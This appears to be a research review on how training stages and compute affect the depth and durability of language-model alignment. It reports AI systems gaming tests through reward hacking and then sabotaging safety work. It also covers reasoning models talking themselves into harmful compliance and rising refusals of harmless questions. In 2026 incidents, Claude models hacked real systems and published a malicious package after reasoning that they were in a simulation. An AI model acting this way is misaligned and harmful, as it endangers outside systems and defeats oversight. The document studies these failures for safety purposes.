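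Suppose a model solves a programming task honestly 30% of the time, cheats its way past the tests 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. If training continues until every attempt passes, honest solutions rise to about 97% and cheating to about 3%, which is still a ratio of 30 to 1. But if a mistake in the task makes an honest solution impossible, the same training raises cheating from 1% to 100%. These figures are only illustrative, because real training also carries habits from one task to another. They show that the same amount of compute, spent on the same kind of reward, can have little effect on a model's honesty or eliminate it, depending on how many tasks can't be solved honestly.

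It is also unclear whether capabilities come from reinforcement learning. It can only reinforce successes that the model already produces at least occasionally, which suggests that most capabilities come from pretraining. If so, Larsen's own principle would favour putting alignment data into pretraining or midtraining, as OpenAI has tried. The ability to pursue a goal over many hours may be an exception, since little text on the internet records it.

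Another possibility is that training matters most when it resembles the situations in which developers will use the model. Writing "I won't do it again" a hundred times may fail to reform a student because it is nothing like being tempted to misbehave. Many alignment researchers worry about an AI running a large organisation of copies of itself, under pressure to make rapid research progress. Pretraining text resembles this situation least. Task training is closer, as are exercises in which developers tempt a model to break a rule and penalise it for doing so, but both are usually smaller in scale. On this view, neither the amount of alignment training nor its contribution to capabilities would determine how deep alignment goes.

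Finally, developers might be able to separate a model's abilities from its inclinations. If they train carefully for alignment before and after the task training, the model could end up using the skills it learned in between for good motives. The insecure-code experiments showed that narrow training can affect general conduct, although in that case the conduct was bad.

### Replacing 5% of the reinforcement learning

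In an OpenAI experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data, which tests whether a small fraction of alignment training can have a large effect. They used a language model to write the replacement data as difficult conversations that combined fifteen desirable traits with twelve domains, such as law and engineering. In one conversation, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a visit in 50 minutes, and the change requires new firmware. The grading criteria reward a low-risk workaround, clear conditions for aborting an update, and a plain statement of the remaining risk.

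The standard model and the model with trait rewards had the same amount of reinforcement learning and the same compute ratio, but the standard model's training did not include these conversations. On unseen conversations of the same kind, the standard model scored 0.406 on average, and the model with trait rewards scored 0.607.

Across the 53 outside evaluations, the model trained with trait rewards scored 9.1 percentage points higher on average. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of its 44 gains were statistically significant, as were 3 losses. Sixteen evaluations used data from real use of OpenAI's products, and the model improved on 14 of them, although by only 3.6 points on average. These gains make it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise artificial tests, but the researchers don't rule that out.

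The trait rewards produced significant gains on seven of the ten tests where a generic helpfulness reward, applied to the same conversations, had produced none. Exposure to ethically difficult situations did little by itself. The domains of the conversations mattered less than the reward, since a version trained without health or science conversations still improved on medical and mental health tests.

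Part of the change was greater caution. The model with trait rewards refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the standard model, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. But in cases where neither model refused, the trait rewards still improved results on 19 of 20 evaluations. The model's capability scores also improved. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of realistic software engineering, rose from 23.4% to 30.5%, and it did better on graduate-level science questions.

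These results count against the idea that alignment must take up a large fraction of training to affect a model broadly. They are also hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Larsen's hypothesis, because 5% of the data is very unlikely to have supplied most of the model's capabilities. A weaker form could still be true. The conversations were realistic, and the model learned from them in the same run that taught it to solve tasks, so they may have been closer to the religious upbringing than to the ethics class. The experiment didn't test this by comparing them with the same training in a separate stage.

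Treating alignment as one quantity that the training raised is also risky. Across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5, the average correlation between alignment evaluations was only about 0.11. A single underlying factor accounted for 28% of the variation, which is more than chance would produce but leaves most of it unexplained. Training can improve dozens of evaluations without improving the one that matters in a particular deployment.

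### Persistence after harmful fine-tuning

When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice, the score of the model trained with trait rewards fell less than that of a model with no reinforcement learning. The table shows how far each score fell.

| Evaluation | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning with trait rewards |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
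| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The reinforcement learning did little to prevent the damage that the fine-tuning was meant to cause, but it greatly limited the spread of that damage to other areas. On the three evaluations unrelated to health, the average loss was 0.36 without reinforcement learning and 0.10 with it. The experiment used a fixed amount of fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much would be needed to remove the model's alignment. The model with trait rewards might have stayed aligned through ten times as much bad advice, or lost its alignment after only a little more.

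Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the trait rewards. If large-scale reinforcement learning entrenches a model's existing behaviour regardless of what it rewards, the protection would come from the total amount of training, and this would be the best evidence for the compute ratio. They call their result preliminary and say that further work must separate the two effects.

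OpenAI's existing standard model, which had the same compute but no trait conversations, could separate the effect of the trait rewards from that of total compute. The trait rewards would be unnecessary for the protection if this model also lost about 0.08 on general misalignment after the same harmful fine-tuning, and essential if it lost about 0.36. Even a loss of 0.08 wouldn't fully establish that total compute explains the protection, because OpenAI's standard mixture may contain some rewards for good conduct.

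Their test of adversarial prompts did use the standard model, so it avoids this problem. A persona prompt that encouraged harmful mental health responses lowered the standard model's average score by 0.211, but lowered that of the model trained with trait rewards by only about 0.032. A prompt that encouraged careful medical advice improved both models almost equally, so the trait rewards hadn't simply made the model ignore personas. Both models had the same ratio of post-training to pretraining compute, and the content of the rewards made the difference. But resistance to prompts and resistance to fine-tuning might have different causes.

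Jagadeesh and colleagues suggest that a few steps of SFT may bring out a persona that the model learned in pretraining, while reinforcement learning entrenches it. They add that reinforcement learning could entrench undesirable personas as well as good ones.

### When training entrenches cheating

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, for example by altering the tests that a program must pass. The best-known evidence that it can lead to other misbehavior is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025). The researchers gave models information about such exploits, in the prompt or in synthetic documents, and then ran reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the exploits would work. The models learned to cheat. Jagadeesh and colleagues recount that, at about the same point in training, the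 models began to misbehave in unrelated ways, including attempts to sabotage safety work, although the tasks rewarded only passing the tests.

The effect is less consistent in other models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with two sizes each of the open Olmo 3 and gpt-oss models, using programming problems with three exploitable flaws. When they described the flaws in the prompt and asked the models not to use them, every model learned to use them under most training settings. When the models were told about the flaws only through about 70,000 synthetic documents, only the two Olmo models learned to use them.

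Broad misalignment followed only sometimes, and much of it showed up in a single test. Among the models that learned from documents alone, the highest overall misalignment score was 12.8%, averaged over six tests. In one of those tests, the model framed a colleague 65% of the time, which contributed 10.8 of the 12.8 points. Some of the misalignment may also have come from the documents, because two of the four models became measurably more misaligned after learning from them, before any reinforcement learning.

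OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar result for versions of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini that had learned to reward hack. Both showed some misaligned behaviour, but neither gave any misaligned answers on the paper's main measure. Learning to reward hack evidently doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned.

Golechha and colleagues' results can't show whether the amount of prior reinforcement learning protected the larger gpt-oss model, which became hardly more misaligned when it learned to cheat. The gpt-oss models had already been through OpenAI's full post-training, while the Olmo models had received only SFT. That difference could fit entrenchment, but the two families also differ in pretraining data, size and the content of their post-training.

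A model could also learn to pursue the approval of whatever is grading it, which OpenAI calls reward-seeking. Such a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. A medical imaging classifier fails in a similar way when it learns to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of the disease. It does well until someone uses it at another hospital. A reward-seeking model might likewise behave perfectly in alignment training, because honesty earns the reward there, and badly where it expects a grader to reward something else. More alignment training of the same kind could then raise the alignment share without deepening the model's alignment in unfamiliar situations.

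Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues that current models often try to appear successful, and that some of this behavior might remain even if developers corrected the incentives in all their existing training environments. When a task's results are hard to check, a failed attempt that looks successful earns much the same reward as a real success.

### What reasoning training does to refusals

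Reasoning training can damage safety even without any cheating. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested reasoning models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and the models they were built from, on the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT. The reasoning models' developers had trained them on mathematics, code and science, with no harmful examples. The original models complied with fewer than 5% of the requests, while the reasoning models complied with 60% to 95%. These rates aren't comparable with the earlier ones from Qi and colleagues, because Yong and Bach set a much lower threshold for harm.

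In 20% to 60% of the successful cases, the model complied after justifying the request in its own reasoning. Asked how to steal customers' card details, for example, one model assumed, unprompted, that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences. When asked directly, the models still classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found a related pattern inside several reasoning models: the tendency to refuse persisted through the early reasoning, then dropped sharply before the answer.

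A model can lose refusals after reasoning training without a high compute ratio. Yong and Bach found this in s1.1, which learned to reason by imitating only about 1,000 examples, and in models that they classify as trained by reinforcement learning alone. A little imitation and a lot of reinforcement learning can both make a model more compliant, so the loss of refusals isn't a reliable sign of how much training a model has had.

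How a model learns to reason affects which behaviours suffer. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, audited open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters that had learned to reason in different ways and compared them with ordinary instruction-tuned models. The table gives averages under neutral instructions, and lower is better in every row.

| Measure | Instruction-tuned | SFT on reasoning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
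|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Refusals of harmless ethics questions | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

Some behaviours improved. Distillation cut the rate at which models leaked private data under attack from 96.5% to 49.7%. The same training also made the models more willing to stereotype, so a single alignment score would hide changes in opposite directions.

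Kini and colleagues suggest that drift from the original model explains the damage, but their measurements only partly support this. On ethics questions, the KL divergence from the instruction-tuned model was 410 for SFT, 27 for distillation and 19 for reinforcement learning, roughly the order that RL's Razor would suggest. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the reinforcement learning model had drifted about as far as the distilled one (346 and 357), yet reinforcement learning had the higher average toxicity score. This comparison is inexact because the KL figures come from individual 1.5-billion-parameter models, while the toxicity scores are averages over several models. DeepScaleR, the reinforcement learning model in the KL comparison, started from DeepSeek's distilled model, so its distance from the instruction-tuned model includes the effect of distillation.

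Restoring refusals takes little training. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety to s1.1's training data, and the resulting model refused over 95% of harmful requests in safety tests while keeping its reasoning ability. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, Kim and colleagues (2026) changed how models organise their reasoning and achieved strong safety results with 1,000 examples and no reinforcement learning.

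One reasoning model tested in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) gave harmful answers to over 40% of requests in JailbreakBench, although its developers had built it on a safety-trained model. Light fine-tuning with the paper's method brought the rate close to zero. The paper takes such recoveries as a sign that reasoning training hides safety mechanisms instead of erasing them. Other repair methods had worse side effects, and one called SafeChain reduced the models' accuracy on reasoning tests by about 20%.

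Safety training for reasoning models can also be superficial. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) found that models may tie refusals to the template surrounding a request instead of to what the user wants, which leaves them fragile and too ready to refuse harmless requests. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't prevent this, because it reinforces a shortcut that earns the reward as much as real understanding. Rewarding safety in the reasoning as well as in the answer can help. *SAVeR²* used this approach to improve both in a 671-billion-parameter model, so it isn't limited to small models.

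Safety that takes little compute to add may be no harder to remove. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that further training could remove the refusals of OpenAI's gpt-oss, even though the model had been through extensive reinforcement learning and safety training. High-compute training evidently doesn't make refusals permanent. We can't tell whether it made them harder to remove, because there is no version of gpt-oss with less reinforcement learning to compare it with.

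To measure the effect, a developer could save checkpoints throughout one long reinforcement learning run and give each the same harmful fine-tuning. If the amount of fine-tuning needed to remove the model's alignment rose steadily while it trained only on tasks, that would support the view that total compute entrenches alignment. Alignment from an earlier stage partly survives such runs. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents explaining the reasons for good conduct, and Jagadeesh and colleagues note that some of the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning.

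### What the 2026 incidents can show

In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic adds to its released products.

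Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. An internal research model stopped its attack when it identified its target as real, while an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after failing to abort its task.

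Anthropic identified two alignment failures. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, which the company calls biased reasoning, and they pursued the task recklessly. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but fresh copies shown the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise a real system. When researchers edited the record to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, it still tended to continue and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

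In these incidents, alignment failed in unfamiliar situations. They show that a model can go through extensive reinforcement learning, including some alignment training, and still act harmfully when an exercise turns out to be real. They aren't evidence of how hard it is to remove alignment by fine-tuning, because nobody had fine-tuned the models to misbehave.

Anthropic looked for the cause in its training but didn't find a single cause. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. Most of these cases came from computer-use tasks in which a flaw had removed the intended solution, much like the impossible programming task described earlier. Within the affected group of tasks, the rate of this behaviour fell from 0.65% early in training to 0.14% late in training, whereas the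 earlier example would predict an increase. Other rewards may have discouraged the behaviour.

The most informative evidence is an experiment on Mythos 5. Anthropic had built training environments that take an ordinary task, make it impossible, and reward the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It left early versions out of the released Mythos 5's training, partly because employees preferred using a version trained without them. The company now calls this a mistake. In a follow-up, researchers continued training a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, using a broader set of alignment environments. A model then graded biased reasoning in simulated exercises from 1 to 10, where 10 was the worst.

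| Model | Average biased reasoning score |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint midway through reinforcement learning | 5.2 |
| Same checkpoint, trained further with more alignment environments | 2.8 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 |

The two later models share the same pretraining and the same first part of reinforcement learning, so the difference between 2.8 and 4.1 must come from what followed. This suggests the kind of reward matters in a frontier model, as it did in OpenAI's experiment. The new environments also fit Larsen's idea unusually well, because they teach restraint within the tasks that build capabilities. However, Anthropic doesn't give the compute used in each branch. Mythos 5's training also included a new penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, which may not have applied to the other branch. Even without the extra environments, the score fell from 5.2 to 4.1, so the rest of the reinforcement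 learning may have helped too.

Another of Anthropic's comparisons supports the link with reward hacking. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic simulated a simplified version of the attack that followed on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of the eight normally trained Claude models it tested carried out the attack. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack, using extra reinforcement learning on exploitable tasks, did so in 38% of runs.

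Newer models did better on the whole. In simulated security exercises with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models took such actions only after correctly concluding that the exercise was a simulation, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

The incidents can't be attributed to a compute ratio, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed one for any of these models. Mythos 5 behaved worse than Opus 5, but its ratio could have been higher or lower. The models also differ in capability, pretraining and training tasks, and a less capable model with the same inclinations might have failed to break in.

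The number of incidents doesn't measure alignment either. Anthropic's wider search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, but most of those transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity. The four incidents depended on one evaluation partner's configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took unauthorised actions.

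Anthropic could get closer to an answer by extending its experiment on the Mythos 5 checkpoint. It would need to report the compute used in each branch and add branches that continue ordinary task training for different lengths of time. If biased reasoning kept falling with more task training alone, total reinforcement learning compute would explain part of the decline.

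## Experiments that put alignment data into earlier training

A developer can add alignment data to pretraining or midtraining and leave post-training unchanged. If the added data is a small part of the text, the compute ratio barely changes, so the ratio would predict no change in the depth of alignment. The timing could still matter, because a model's elasticity, its tendency to fall back toward its pretraining behaviour, would do less harm if that behaviour were already good.

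Some researchers have tested this by adding documents that describe AI systems behaving well. Others have inserted safety judgments into ordinary web text, or deleted text on hazardous subjects.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

A base model learns what an AI assistant is like from the text it trains on, which includes science fiction and safety research about AI systems that deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice and colleagues tested whether this text makes models less aligned. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained them on 50 billion more. One model trained on the unmodified data, and another on a version with most discussion of AI removed. For two more models, they added synthetic documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices, equal to about 1% of the data at each stage. The AI took the aligned action in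 one model's documents and the misaligned action in the other's.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining and midtraining data | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
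| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article questions, with about 2,800 documents per question. They didn't cover the situations in the textbook questions, so the improvement on those wasn't memorisation. It still only shows generalisation to similar questions, because the same model wrote both sets in the same two-choice format.

All four models then went through the same SFT, on about 4 billion tokens, and the same DPO. When prompted to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the unmodified model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned-AI documents. Both models had compute ratios of about 0.01, and the extra documents lowered the ratio by about 1% of its value. The advantage persisted after harmless fine-tuning, but the documents did not protect models against emergent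 misalignment.

However, the comparison was biased towards the early data, because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as requests for toxic content, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking. Post-training on situations like those in the test might have closed the gap. Oddly, after post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI was also better aligned than the unmodified model. Training on documents about the subject may have helped regardless of how the AI in them behaved.

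### OpenAI's test on a reasoning model

In March 2026, OpenAI tried the same documents on a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. The researchers took a model that had finished standard pretraining and trained one version on 230,000 documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens) and a second on 230,000 documents about misaligned AI. A third version got no extra midtraining. All three then went through SFT and RLVR on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the effect of the documents. The three versions had similar general capabilities after training.

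On the multiple-choice questions from the original experiment, the versions ranked in the expected order, with the aligned-AI version first and the misaligned-AI version last. The gaps between them were smaller than in the original, and even smaller on the textbook questions.

Most of the difference in effect between the two kinds of document disappeared in chat. The aligned-AI and misaligned-AI versions scored about the same on five of OpenAI's seven chat tests, which included compliance with its published rules, deception in conversations drawn from real ChatGPT use, and willingness to blackmail. The aligned-AI version did better on blackmail, and the misaligned-AI version did better on a test of sustained concern for human well-being.

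All three versions had statistically indistinguishable average scores on agentic tests, which included opportunities to break rules secretly and coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. The aligned-AI version did best on tests of collusion between agents and log falsification, and worst on one that involved verifying long documents.

Both midtrained versions did at least as well as the third version on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment more salient to the model, whichever action the AI in them took. But no version trained on 340 million tokens of unrelated text, so the experiment can't rule out a benefit from extra midtraining in general.

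Outside the multiple-choice questions, reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during this training, although the model was rewarded only for task success. This is some evidence that task training can improve a model's ordinary conduct. OpenAI did not test whether the training also made that conduct harder to remove.

Tice replied that the results were partly encouraging. The differences on multiple-choice questions and some of the benefits in chat had lasted through reinforcement learning on the scale of o4-mini, and the models had improved on a few agentic tests that resembled the documents. Tice accepted that it seems harder to turn descriptions of good behaviour into good behaviour by agents, but added that the team had made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and that better documents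 could do considerably more.

The documents were probably also a much smaller share of the training data than in the original experiment, where they made up about 1%. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its pretraining data, but if it was 10 trillion tokens, the documents would have added about 0.003%. The result is good evidence that this dataset, in this amount, doesn't align a reasoning model's actions as an agent, but it is weaker evidence about midtraining in general. Anthropic trains Claude on documents consistent with its constitution, alongside SFT and reinforcement learning, and reports that each of the three reduces misalignment in tests unlike the training data.

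### How later training overrides midtrained values

Midtraining may matter most when post-training does not fully determine a model's motives. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the models should behave. Two models given identical alignment fine-tuning afterward could adopt different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed.

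Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined how fragile this effect is in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a task in which a model chooses a ship's crew for a trading run, either by following a charter of rules or by hiring the cheapest crew. They midtrained GLM-4.5-Air (about 110 billion parameters) on 190 million tokens about dispatchers motivated either by the charter or by profit. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

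The researchers then replaced 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. The charter-trained model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. In conversation, though, the charter-trained model explained and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

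This is less surprising than it seems from the token counts, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both motives equally well and so favoured neither. Suppose midtraining had made the charter a thousand times more likely than profit as the explanation of a dispatcher's choices. If each conflicting example is nine times as likely under the profit motive as under the charter, four of them would shift the odds to more than six to one in favour of profit. Training isn't exact probabilistic inference, but the calculation shows how a few informative examples can outweigh a very large amount of background text.

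Midtraining also generalised weakly to rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated. When Baines and colleagues fine-tuned on examples of only five of the charter's seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without charter midtraining. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model improved only from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the midtraining documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them.

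Replacing SFT with reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. In a newer Gemma model, charter midtraining raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after SFT on the ambiguous task, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Versions that reasoned in writing sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

Later training can weaken a midtrained value even without opposing it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 76.8% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40.4% for one trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content. After further training on 5,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, the models scored 52.2% and 51.7%,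 respectively. The documents may have had a larger initial effect because they supplied 5.12 million tokens of training signal, compared with 0.19 million from the pairs. Both models started from the same instruction-tuned Llama, so the comparison tests the format of the data but not the timing of the training.

The subject of the later training also matters. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) fine-tuned a model midtrained on compassion documents, using 5,000 examples of either general assistance or coding. The model scored 60.2% on the test's English questions before fine-tuning, 35.7% after the general examples, and 65.2% after the coding examples, which was not significantly different from the starting score. Reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts lowered the score more, to 15.4% after helpfulness training and 30.3% after coding. The difference between subjects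 also appeared in languages absent from the fine-tuning data.

Some of the damage may not be specific to compassion, because the score on control questions also fell from 56% to 22% after general SFT. These questions check that a model doesn't extend moral concern to things that can't feel. The general dataset also has known errors, and the two reinforcement learning runs used different reward models. Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness training interferes more because it draws on the same internal representations as moral judgment, but they didn't measure those representations. The number of later examples can't explain the difference, since it was the same for both subjects.

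### Safety judgments inside pretraining text

Besides documents about good behaviour, early alignment data can include safety labels on web text. *Beyond Safe Data* (June 2026) proposes using such labels to train a model to check its own text. The researchers split web documents into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one "safe" or "unsafe", with a category of harm if it was unsafe. They inserted each label after its segment and ended the document after an unsafe label, so that the model would learn to stop. They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens in this format and used it again in SFT.

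The model's attack success rate was 0% after fine-tuning on school mathematics and 7% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Two comparison models exceeded 75% after fine-tuning on harmful examples. One had ordinary pretraining and safety post-training, and the other, SafeLM, was pretrained on filtered and rewritten data.

These results depend on two safeguards that only a company controlling the fine-tuning could impose. The researchers mixed about 30 examples from each model's original SFT data into the attacker's dataset. For the model with safety judgments, they also changed the chat template, the fixed text around a conversation, so that every answer began with a judgment. With neither safeguard, as on a downloaded copy, that model's ASR was 20.75% after fine-tuning on the mathematics and 79.5% after fine-tuning on the harmful examples.

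The researchers also trained a model that saw the judgments only in post-training. With the safeguards in place, it too resisted harmless fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning soon erased its habit of judging its own text. Pretraining on the judgments clearly helped, but it also supplied far more of them, roughly 700 million in 100 billion tokens at about one per 100 words. The advantage could come from that quantity and variety as much as from learning the habit early.

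### Knowledge a model never had

The strongest resistance to fine-tuning comes from removing data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text filtered to exclude dual-use biology, which has both legitimate and dangerous applications. Their stricter filter used a keyword list and removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. They tested the models with questions about laboratory methods and viruses, as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about these subjects than the model trained on unfiltered text, and did about as well on other subjects.

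The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models remained substantially resistant through 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards added in post-training had consistently failed within several hundred. For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, to the unfiltered model. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but restored none of the missing knowledge in the filtered models.

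The filtered models had no post-training, so their ratio of post-training to pretraining compute was zero. The safeguard that required post-training failed sooner than filtering did.

Missing knowledge is harder to restore because learning one fact often does little to teach another. If a hazardous subject consists of 10,000 independent facts and an attacker has examples covering 100 of them, fine-tuning can restore at most 1% of the subject. Yet 100 harmful answers were enough to break aligned models that already had the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier work that describes fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities, which further fine-tuning can revive. A model trained on filtered data has much less hazardous knowledge to revive.

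Real facts aren't fully independent, though. In an artificial medical world built for *Beyond Safe Data*, small models learned which drugs cause which outcomes from text that never explained how to bring about a harmful one. After harmless fine-tuning, they still complied with 43.2% of requests for such instructions by reversing facts they had learned. Deleting every mention of harmful outcomes nearly eliminated this compliance, but cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

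An attacker can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt. The filtered biology models answered well when given a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped prevent this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and a supplied passage.

Filtering is less promising for values, because a suppressed tendency to deceive doesn't depend on specialised facts that a developer could leave out. A model also needs some understanding of deception to recognise and avoid it. When Tice and colleagues removed discussion of AI from the pretraining data, it reduced misaligned choices much less than adding good examples did.

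### Separating timing from amount

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the timing most directly in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, using only safe text until they introduced two other kinds of data: harmful text rewritten to explain its dangers, and examples of refusals. They introduced these at the start, after 20% or 60% of training, or never.

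Starting earliest wasn't always best. With ordinary sampling, the base and instruction-tuned models were safest when the change came after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. The base model that saw only safe text was the least safe, which is further reason to doubt that filtering works as well for behavior as for knowledge.

The order changed when the researchers tagged harmful text during pretraining and used a decoding method that avoids continuations likely to lead to the tag. Starting at 0% was then usually safest, perhaps because the model had longer to learn what the tag meant. But starting at 20% or 60% was again better for resisting optimised adversarial prompts with this method.

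Models that started earlier also trained on more safety data. The model that started at 0% trained on the modified mixture for all 600 billion tokens, and the one that started at 60% trained on it for 240 billion. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data did not consistently produce safer models, so the amount of data alone can't explain the pattern. The amount could still have offset or exaggerated an effect of timing.

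Tice and colleagues also tried adding their aligned-AI documents late. One model received about 500 million tokens of them in a short stage after midtraining, and another received about 5.5 billion spread throughout pretraining and midtraining. After identical post-training, the first model chose misaligned actions 15.2% of the time and the second 13.2%. Late placement may have made each document more effective, or 500 million tokens may have been enough to produce nearly the full benefit.

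Neither experiment gave a model the same documents after post-training. That comparison matters most for the compute ratio, because it is the only one in which the alignment data would count as post-training. The experiment would also need to keep the number of tokens and the format the same, and then measure how much fine-tuning it takes to undo the result.
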